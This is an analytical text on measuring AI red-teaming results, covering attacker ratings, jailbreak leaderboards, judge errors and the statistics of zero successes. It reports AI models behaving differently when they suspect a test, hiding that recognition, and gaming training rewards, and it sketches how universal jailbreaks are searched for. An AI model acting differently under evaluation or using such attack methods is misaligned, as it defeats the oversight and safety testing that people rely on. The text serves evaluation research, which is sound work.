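For most security purposes, the best attacker matters more than the average one, because a single person who finds a way past a target's defences can reuse it or share it. A developer therefore wants to know whether anyone in a realistic group of attackers would succeed.

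If 20 attackers each have an independent 10% chance of breaking a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A report that gave only the 10% average would make the target seem much safer than it is.

The chance of a break is lower when the attackers think alike. Suppose the 20 attackers come from four schools of five people each, and everyone in a school tries the same things. The team is then equivalent to four independent attackers, and the chance of a break is 34%. Attackers in real groups are less alike than this. If the correlation between any two attackers' results is 0.2, and the chance of success follows the beta distribution from the earlier examples, the chance of a break is 54%, about the same as for seven or eight independent attackers. Doubling the team to 40 would raise it only to 64%.

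Attackers can think alike without communicating. In the 2026 contest, nine people contributed to one of the five groups of nearly identical attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge of familiar techniques may lead attackers to the same idea. The 2025 challenge prohibited participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended, which should have kept them more independent, but such a rule may not prevent this kind of overlap. Hiring someone with a different background may therefore add more to a team than hiring another person with the same training, even if the newcomer succeeds less often. In the 400-run experiment, GPT-4o-mini was less reliable than Gemini Flash-Lite but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The paper describes this variety as an advantage for finding as many weaknesses as possible.

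For a given average success rate, differences in skill raise the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, whereas shared ideas lower it. Suppose one attacker has a 60% chance of success and the other 19 have 2% each, for an average of 4.9%. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 73%, compared with 63% for 20 attackers at 4.9% each. Without the strongest attacker, the uneven team's chance falls to 32%, so the result of the test depends heavily on whether that person was available.

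The best observed score tends to overstate the best attacker's skill. On the 50-goal test, 20 attackers who all had a true success rate of 30% would produce a top score of about 42% on average. The more attackers take part, the higher the top score gets by chance. A tester who wants to estimate the best attacker's skill should therefore pick the top scorers on one set of goals and measure them on another.

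### Rating attackers and targets together

Success rates can't be compared directly between attackers who have faced different targets. Suppose Anna succeeds on 10% of goals against a strong target, and Ben on 30% against a weak one. A third attacker, Carla, succeeds on 5% against the strong target and 40% against the weak one. Anna did better than Carla against the strong target, and Ben did worse than Carla against the weak one, so Anna is probably the most skilled of the three, even though her success rate is lower than Ben's.

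Rating systems apply this reasoning to many attackers and targets at once. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, each player has a rating, and the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)),

where E_A and E_B are the ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models by having them set puzzles for each other, points out that only differences between ratings have meaning. It also estimates each model's ability to set puzzles separately from its ability to solve them. A red-team rating would need the same separation, since a model can be a good attacker and a weak target.

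Elo ratings are usually updated after every match. *am-ELO* (2025) criticises this procedure because the final ratings depend heavily on the order of the matches. Fitting all results at once, as *The Token Games* does, avoids this dependence.

Item response theory, developed for educational tests, adds the difficulty of the questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, subtracts a question's difficulty from a student's ability to get the log-odds of a correct answer. A version for red teaming could be

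logit(probability of success) = attacker's skill − target's strength − goal's difficulty.

In the example, it predicts that Anna would succeed on about 58% of goals against the weak target, and Ben on about 3% against the strong one. Panfilov and colleagues' curve has nearly the same form but uses exam scores instead of fitted ratings. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a Rasch model as one of several ways to predict how often attacks on a new target will succeed, given the target's results on 1 to 100 test requests and the results of other models.

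These ratings all assume that attackers, targets and goals each differ along a single scale. The 2026 contest partly supports this. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those found on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also highlights this asymmetry in its account of the contest, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so an attacker who specialises in one developer's models could have a high rating and still do badly against other developers' models. The tester can check for this by holding back some of the results, predicting them from the ratings, and seeing whether the errors cluster around certain attackers or developers.

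A perfect record also produces an infinite rating, because a higher rating always fits it better. The five participants who tied on 924 would get infinitely high skill ratings if they really achieved every goal, and a target that nobody has beaten would get an infinitely high difficulty rating. The usual remedy is to assume in advance that extreme ratings are unlikely, but then the assumption partly determines the rating.

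Finally, ratings measure how well an attacker satisfies the judge. In the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues found submissions that had passed the automated judges without meeting the real criteria. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which automated attackers competed against five defended models. An automated tool confirmed most of the RedTWIZ team's successes, but human judges accepted far fewer, and none against one of the defenders. If some attackers are better than others at exploiting such a tool, a rating that relies on it will count that ability as skill, and the ability will persist from one test to the next as real skill does.

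## The opponent's form on the day of the test

A chess player with an Elo rating of 2500 plays with a fever and loses to someone rated 2100. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means a 91% chance of winning, so the stronger player would lose about one such game in eleven even when healthy. If the fever lowers the player's strength by 300 points, the chance of losing rises to 36%. The defeat proves that the player can lose with a fever, but it is weak evidence about the player's usual strength and shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of the winner by much. Ten more games that evening wouldn't show how strong the player usually is, because the fever would affect all of them.

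The attack success rate (ASR) in an adversarial evaluation depends on the form of both the attacker and the target on the day of the test. Either a tired attacker or an unusually cautious target can produce a low rate, and a single test can't distinguish between the two.

Unlike a chess player, who has to play on the appointed day, a real attacker can keep coming back until the target is at its weakest. If the attack success rate against a target averages 10% and varies between days with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest rate in five days will average about 16%.

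### Fifteen models and one reasoning setting

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published a test of 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes two sets of attacks. In the single-turn test, each model gave one response to each of 2,006 prompts. In the multi-turn test, attackers could adapt during a conversation, and they made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

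| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models ranked differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant models in the single-turn test but had the sixth-highest rate in the multi-turn test. A buyer who looked only at the single-turn results would have chosen GPT-5.4 over Nova 2 Lite.

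One model's single-turn and multi-turn rates are harder to compare. The single-turn rate counts prompts and the multi-turn rate counts attacks within conversations, so they measure different quantities. Nova Lite's drop from 64% single-turn to 29% multi-turn doesn't mean that persistence made attackers less effective.

Small differences in the multi-turn column are also weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. Each model faced about 466 attacks, and the published intervals were calculated as if these were independent, although a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If outcomes within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would widen from about ±4 to ±7 points. The order of the eight models between 8% and 16% is therefore largely uncertain.

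The gap between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is far too large to be luck. They differ only in a setting that controls whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn rate by 44.8 points. Even if each conversation counted as a single result, the standard error of that difference would be only about 6 points. Conley and Chang don't establish why the setting matters so much. They also took the success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation without rechecking them, so some of the gap could come from a judge that mislabels one mode more often than the other.

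Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that models need extra protection. It also works with two of the developers whose models it tested; *Shields up*, its guide for customers, mentions a collaboration with Anthropic and access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model. Neither interest gives Cisco an obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between two settings of an xAI model, so that finding is easier to trust than its general claim that published safety scores understate the risk.

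Cisco's rates are for models without the filters and system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) that finished products usually have. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that such protections "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", which is plausible, but Cisco's test did not measure their effect.

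### When a setting counts as form

One could object that the Grok result has nothing to do with form. The target includes its settings, so Grok with reasoning and Grok without it are two different targets, and it is unsurprising that their success rates differ.

The objection is right when the setting is known and fixed. If a bank tests its chatbot with reasoning on and always runs it that way, the setting is part of the target. But the bank may not control the setting. If the provider turns reasoning off when demand is high, a test on a quiet morning covers only one of the conditions customers will meet. If reasoning were off in a fifth of conversations, the weighted average of the two Grok rates would be about 52%, which neither test would have shown. The setting is then like the fever, a temporary condition that happened to be present or absent during the test.

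A constant difference between test and use causes systematic error and is neither form nor a trait of the deployed target. If the bank tests without its filter but always uses it with customers, every test overstates the risk. If the filter blocks 90% of otherwise successful attacks, a measured success rate of 20% corresponds to 2% in use. Testing on more days would not remove this error.

Unannounced updates are harder to classify because the tester can't see them. A tester can mistake an update for a bad day until the change persists. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI data to track misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, such as producing disallowed content or deceiving the user about tool use. The rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between that model and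 its successor. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, so not all of the variation is form. A developer who compared one week of each model could easily credit the new one with a difference that came from the choice of weeks.

The study also shows how far a test environment can differ from the live product. The researchers had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations from an earlier deployment and used the results to predict how it would behave in live use. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live data. For "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error apparently came from differences between the test environment and the product, and much less from changes in what users asked.

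### Models that recognise a test

Reasoning models sometimes write that the user may be testing them. If that suspicion makes them refuse more often, the test may overstate how often they would refuse real attackers. The suspicion can be present on every day of testing, so averaging results across days doesn't remove its effect.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that someone is testing it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 35 open models and 200 harmful requests in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered the average compliance rate from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Test recognition alone therefore can't explain the drop, and perhaps any mention of consequences makes these models more cautious. The effect also varied widely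 between models, and compliance fell by up to 44.3 points in individual models.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may have a different effect when it arises without prompting. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, which they chose because the model mentioned tests unusually often when answering them. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety.

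These percentages show only a correlation, because a blatantly harmful request may provoke both suspicion and refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences into reasoning that had contained no mention of a test and let the model continue. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher after a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (Part of the paper gives the effects with the opposite sign, apparently because of a mix-up between compliance and refusal.) The kind of test the model suspects therefore affects its behaviour. The experiment compared only kinds of suspicion, so it doesn't show how much the model would refuse with no suspicion.

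Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, identified the internal activity that accompanies remarks about tests and edited three open models to strengthen or weaken it. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Weakening test recognition raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out from 20% to 42%. The same change lowered QwQ-32B's share from 36% to 29%, while strengthening recognition raised it to 56%. If these edits isolate test recognition, then recognizing a test makes Qwen3-32B look safer than it is and QwQ-32B look more dangerous, so no single correction would work for both.

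That condition is doubtful. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changes most when its reasoning mentions a test, and fixed 30,000 of them at their average activity. On requests where the model didn't mention a test either with or without this intervention, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%.

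About half of the fall in refusals came from these neurons' direct influence on refusing, apart from their role in recognising tests. The missing remarks about tests explained at most 4% to 10%, and recognition that the model didn't put into words explained at most the remaining 39% to 47%. Roughly half of the effect in such experiments may therefore have nothing to do with recognising a test. The two studies also found opposite effects for QwQ-32B, which carried out fewer harmful tasks after Abdelnabi and Salem's edit but refused less often after this one. They used different tasks and measures, but the contradiction is a good reason not to treat either number as the size of the bias.

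*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Those features may influence behaviour in other ways, so reduced awareness of being tested may not fully explain the increase in misbehaviour.

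A tester can't rule out recognition just because the model never mentions a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to write code differently in tests than in ordinary use. After they removed every detected remark about tests from the reasoning, the difference was still 7 points in one model and 65 in the other. Because they trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that silent recognition is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

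The bias that suspicion introduces into an adversarial evaluation depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during the evaluation than during a real attack. A criminal's request can also look like a test, and if real attacks aroused just as much suspicion, there would be no such bias. Suppose the model suspects a test in 30% of test conversations and 10% of real attacks, and refuses 80% of the time when suspicious and 35% otherwise. If the suspicion caused the whole difference in refusals, the test would understate the attacks' success rate by 0.2 × 45, or 9 points.

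More realistic tests should narrow the gap. Williams and colleagues found that when a model continued real conversations, it showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in live use. This approach is hard to use for rare and serious attacks because few real examples exist. Realism may also stop working as models learn more about what evaluations look like. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), three families of models got better safety scores after training on documents that described typical features of evaluations. Such knowledge stays in the model, so testing on another day won't remove it.

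### The attacker's good and bad days

Human attackers perform better on some days than on others. Tiredness and time pressure probably lower their success rate, and experience with the target probably raises it. There seems to be little published evidence on how large these effects are in red teaming, so a tester has to design the test to limit their influence instead of correcting the results for them.

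Learning during the test is the easiest change in form to see. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, successes against two models rose sharply once participants had found attacks that worked widely. An average over the whole contest doesn't describe the beginning or the end. If a team's success rate rises steadily from 2% on the first day to 10% on the fifth, the average is 6%, but a patient attacker who has learned as much as the team had by the fifth day would succeed about 10% of the time.

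Learning and fatigue can both distort a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. If a team attacks the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, practice makes the new version look weaker and tiredness makes it look stronger. The usual remedy is to have half the team start with the new version. Suppose that, without practice, 10% of attacks succeed against either version, and that practice adds 4 percentage points in the second session. Each version then averages 12%, and the false difference disappears. The remedy works less well if practice on the old version helps more against the new one than the other way round.

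An opponent's familiarity with a target is somewhere between skill and form. It lasts longer than tiredness, but it can lose its value when the developer updates the target.

Pay affects how hard attackers try and which goals they attempt. A flat fee gives them little reason to persist with a difficult goal, while a bonus for each success draws them to easy ones. Once attackers have earned the maximum for a goal, they have no financial reason to keep working on it. Low success on some goals may therefore reflect the payment scheme more than the target's strength.

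Attack programs don't get tired, but those that rely on a hosted model can become weaker or stronger when that model changes. If the provider updates the model and it begins refusing to help with attacks, every target will look safer.

Testers can distinguish changes in the attackers' form from changes in the target's by holding one side constant. If they send the same stored attacks to the target every day, a lasting change in the success rate suggests that the target has changed. They can also have the same people attack both the target and an unchanging model on the testers' own computers. If the attackers' success falls against both on the same day, the attackers are the likelier cause.

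### A thousand attempts on one day

Repetition reduces luck only in whatever varies between the repetitions. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between days, D the number of test days and N the total number of attempts, divided equally among the days. If each attempt uses a fresh goal and the days are independent, then

variance of the measured ASR ≈ τ²/D + α(1 − α)/N.

The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for α = 10% and τ = 5 points.

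| Plan | From the day | From the attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts on one day | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 attempts on one day | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 attempts on each of five days | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 200 attempts on each of five days | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Testing on five separate days reduces the 5-point error from the choice of day to 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, while running a thousand attempts on one day does not reduce it. With these numbers, 100 attempts spread over five days give a more precise estimate than 1,000 on a single day.

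The 5-point value of τ is an assumption, and the true value for attack success could be much smaller or larger. The closest measurements are of other behaviour, such as the daily and weekly rhythms in GPT-4o's physics scores and the weekly variation in ChatGPT's misbehaviour. If τ is only 1 point, the number of attempts matters more than the number of days, and running 1,000 attempts on one day is the better plan.

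Testing on five days also helps less if the days are similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between days, the error from the choice of days falls only to 3.9 points. Five consecutive mornings may share the same system prompt, level of demand and tired team, so it is better to spread the tests over several weeks and different times of day.

Testing on several days also allows the tester to estimate τ. Suppose 200 attempts on each of five days give success rates of 4%, 8%, 9%, 13% and 16%. The variance of these rates is 21.5 squared percentage points. Luck in 200 attempts accounts for about 4.5, which leaves 17 for differences between days, so τ is about 4.1 points. Five days are too few to estimate τ precisely, but they are enough to correct an interval that is too narrow. Treating the results as 1,000 independent attempts would give a rate of 10% with a margin of about 2 points. The margin calculated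 from the five daily rates is nearly 6 points, using the larger multiplier needed for such a small sample (2.78 instead of 1.96).

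## When no attack succeeds

In the earlier chatbot example, Monday's tester tried 50 goals and achieved none. Zero successes are good evidence against a high success rate but weak evidence against a low one. The more attempts made without a success, the lower the rate the test can rule out.

### The rule of three

The probability that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − α)^n, falls as the success rate α rises. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of α at which this probability is only 5%. Setting (1 − α)^n = 0.05 and solving for α gives

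upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% |

Monday's pass therefore can't rule out a true success rate of 5%, let alone the 2% in the example. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success, or 473 attempts with one success. The target's true rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. Even at a true rate of 0.2%, 299 attempts have a 45% chance of producing at least one success.

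The bound assumes independent attempts and a judge that detects every success. If 100 similar goals are only as informative as 33 independent ones, the bound rises from 3% to about 9%. If the goals are independent but the judge misses 10% of successes, the bound rises from 3% to 3.3%.

### How much the prior matters

The 95% is how often such bounds hold over many tests, not the probability that this target's rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior, which is a probability distribution assigned to the rate before the test.

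If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after n failures the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1) and 100 failures, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/101), or 2.9%, almost the same as the earlier bound. With a = b = 0.5, another common choice, the bound is 1.9%.

The prior has a much larger effect on whether the tester should believe that no attack works at all. Suppose the tester starts with a 1% belief that the target is unbreakable. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely for a breakable target, 100 failures raise that belief to about 50%. If the tester instead expects a breakable target to have a success rate of 0.1%, the same 100 failures raise it only to 1.1%, because 100 attacks on such a target would all fail 90% of the time.

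The second assumption better fits experience with leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AISI's work, Davies reports a 100% success rate across all systems tested, although the time needed to break some of them rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Testers should therefore expect that a working attack exists and ask how hard it is to find.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

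In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test that found no universal jailbreak for two of four leading models. The test built its attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three are core strategies, which can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others modify or follow up on the request. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations.

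The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, with about the same number for each core strategy. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand, also spread evenly across the core strategies, using components that tend to work in practice. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

The attack goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Because running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, the researchers used three stages, which they applied separately to each combination of attack, model and domain:

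1. The attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 different goals.
3. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of all 72 goals, or 54.

The early stages probably screened out few good attacks. If results on different goals are independent, an attack with a 75% success rate has a 97% chance of passing the first stage. An attack with a 25% success rate has an 11% chance of passing the first stage and less than a 1% chance of passing the second.

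The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues say that their expert-guided attacks included roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as their random ones, even though the expert set was only half as large. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, 46% and 1.8% were. Both sets of attacks did well in the same domains (the rank correlation was 0.93 over ten combinations of model and domain), so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively than the random attacks did.

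Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first stage at a medium reasoning level, while the other two models ran it at a high level. The researchers think models are easier to break when they reason less, so this difference, if anything, strengthens the result for the two models that withstood the attacks, Fable 5 and Sol.

### How the researchers calculated the cost

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,200 comes from a different calculation, which estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. This attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each with a few attempts, and tests only the promising ones thoroughly. The expected cost is

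c · [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] · (V / Σw) · R,

where

- c is the average price of an attempt;
- K₁ = 8 is the number of attempts for screening a candidate, and K = 103 is the number for confirming it;
- s is the average probability that a candidate passes the screening;
- V is the number of candidates, and Σw is the sum of their probabilities of passing both steps, so V/Σw is the average number of candidates the attacker has to try;
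- R is a correction for redundant attacks.

Confirmation takes 103 attempts because the researchers want an 80% chance of recognising an attack with a true success rate of 85%, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose rate is 75%. If 5% of candidates pass the screening, screening reduces the average from 103 attempts per candidate to about 13. The estimated cost for chemical weapons requests on Grok is $102 with screening and $719 without.

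The correction R depends on how similar the working attacks are. The similarity of two attacks is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, excluding components common to all candidates. If m equally successful attacks all have pairwise similarity ρ, R equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is also the design effect for grouped goals. For ten attacks with a similarity of 0.5, R is 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated attacks.

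This correction is questionable as an estimate of the attacker's effort. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries them in random order finds the first after about 91 candidates on average, however similar the ten are. Similarity matters more to the developer, who can probably stop ten near-duplicates with one fix.

When no candidate works, Σw is practically zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set Σw to 3, following the rule of three, and get $14,200. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the formula gives an average, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. With a 0.3% chance per candidate, an attacker needs 333 candidates on average but has a 26% chance of success within the first 100.

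The paper gives the same minimum cost, $14,200, whether or not the attacker screens candidates, which doesn't fit the formula. If hardly any candidates pass the screening, an attacker who screens makes about 8 attempts per candidate and one who doesn't makes 103, so the minimum should be about 13 times lower with screening. If $14,200 is right without screening, the minimum with screening would be about $1,100. The paper also gives $14,200 for all four models in biology, although the price per attempt probably differs between them.

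The claim that costs differ "over a hundredfold" is therefore much less certain than the ranking. The ranking stayed the same under all the settings the researchers tried. It is also clear from the counts alone, since the same 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on one model, 18 on another and none on the other two.

### What zero in 1,000 leaves open

By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks means fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. If the researchers had drawn uniformly from 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still work.

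The actual draws were spread evenly across core strategies, which may not have equal numbers of valid combinations. The 0.3% bound therefore applies to further draws by the same procedure, and the number of working combinations could be higher or lower than 300,000. The bound for any one core strategy is also much weaker, because each had only about 43 random attacks. Up to 7% of the attacks based on a given strategy could be universal.

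The expert's 500 failed attacks are probably the stronger evidence. On Gemini, the expert's attacks were universal about 26 times as often as the random ones. If the same ratio held for a model on which 0.3% of random attacks were universal, about 8% of the expert's attacks would be too, and 500 of them would produce about 40 universal jailbreaks. The 500 failures don't give a formal bound, though, because the expert's attacks were not a random sample from any population.

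Both sets also leave out the attacks most likely to work on a strong target. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, although they consider these methods particularly effective where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, using the same 1,500 attacks. Yet AISI had developed one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version than the one AISI broke.

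The result for Claude Fable 5 also applies to only one version. Anthropic suspended the model in June after the US government raised concerns about a jailbreak, and brought it back on 1 July with a system for blocking such attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. The Decoder reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often. FAR.AI's test used only harmful goals, so it couldn't measure how often the classifier flags harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also have a perfect record.

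Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help an attacker. Some chemistry and explosives requests could have legitimate uses, and the costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

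### Successes that the evaluator missed

The researchers could also have missed a universal jailbreak among the 1,500 attacks. Their automated evaluator scores each response from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. When the researchers compared the evaluator's verdicts with human labels for 600 responses, they found that it had counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of actual successes.

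The evaluator did worst in biology. In the paper's preliminary table it missed 21 of 61 successes, or 34%, and after a second, blind review of the disagreements it had missed 20 of 60. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applies to the evaluator's verdicts and doesn't allow for missed successes. At a miss rate of 34%, an attack that worked on every biology goal would therefore be recorded as succeeding on only about 66% of them. If the misses were independent, it would reach the threshold of 54 out of 72 goals only about 6% of the time.

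The evaluator missed 11% of successes in cyber, so the same attack would have a recorded success rate of 89% there and pass easily. Missed successes could therefore plausibly explain a zero in biology, but they are a poor explanation for one in cyber.

The biology miss rate is uncertain because the researchers chose the sample partly by the evaluator's verdicts. Of the 80 biology responses in the sample, the evaluator had accepted 40, all of which were genuine successes, and rejected 40, half of which were also genuine. If the evaluator accepted only 10% of all biology responses, and half of the rest were genuine successes, it would miss 45 of every 55 successes, or 82%. However, ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 counted as universal in biology, so the evaluator probably misses fewer successes for some attacks than for others.

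Timm and colleagues reply that missed successes don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar. In the human-labelled sample, the miss rates were similar for the two weaker models, at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for Grok 4.3. But the reviewers confirmed no successes in the 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 or the 100 from GPT-5.5, so the sample can't provide a miss rate for any Claude or GPT model.

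Those 200 responses still provide some reassurance. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3% of each model's responses were genuine successes, so the evaluator can't have missed successes on a large scale. But it could have missed a rare universal jailbreak, since one working attack among 1,000 would account for only about 0.1% of the responses.

The reply is convincing for the overall ranking because the gaps between the models are so large. The August security index from F5 (2026), an outside security company, supports that ranking, with Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In biology, however, all four models had zero universal jailbreaks, so the test can't rank them there. Some of those zeros may well reflect good protection, since the providers' filters blocked at least 80% of the unaltered biology requests to every model.

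### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When a test does find flaws, testers can estimate how many remain partly from how often they rediscover the same ones. Ecologists use a similar method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the method to the faults that independent inspectors find in the same program.

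Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws in a chatbot and another finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it is equally good at finding all flaws, its 15 are about half of the total, so there are about 30. In general,

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws found by both.

The two teams found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about five.

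The method underestimates the number of flaws when the teams find the same ones easy. Suppose a chatbot has 100 flaws, 20 obvious and 80 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious flaw and a 5% chance of finding any obscure one. Each team then finds about 20 flaws, and about 13 of them are the same. Because the overlap is so large, the formula gives a total of only 31. The teams have found about 27 flaws between them, so four seem to remain when there are actually about 73. If the teams instead divide the work, they overlap less than chance would predict and the estimate is too high.

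A related method, Good-Turing estimation, needs only one list of reports. If n reports contain s flaws that appear exactly once, the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is about s/n. For example, if testers sort 200 successful attacks into 30 flaws, 12 of which appear once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%. The estimate treats each of the 200 attacks as equally likely to have come last. The last attack would have revealed a new flaw only if its flaw appeared nowhere else on the list, which is true of 12 of the 200.

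In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend s/n for deciding when software is ready for release. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In one of their simulations, with 25 reports and 20 equally common bugs, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples.

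An extension predicts how many new flaws further testing would reveal. *Smoothed* Good-Turing estimation, which *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what it has shown, combines the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and so on, with alternating signs. Suppose that 12 of the 30 flaws appear once, six twice and four three times. Using these three counts, the formula for another 200 successes gives

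(7/8 × 12) − (1/2 × 6) + (1/8 × 4) = 8 new flaws.

The fractions reduce the influence of the later counts, which would otherwise make long-range predictions unstable.

All these estimates depend on what counts as the same flaw. If each of the expert's 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok counts as a separate flaw, every flaw appears once and s/n is 100%. If all attacks with the same core strategy count as one flaw, s/n is probably close to zero, because hardly any flaw would appear only once. The two models with no universal jailbreaks have no discoveries to compare, so only the rule of three can be used for them.

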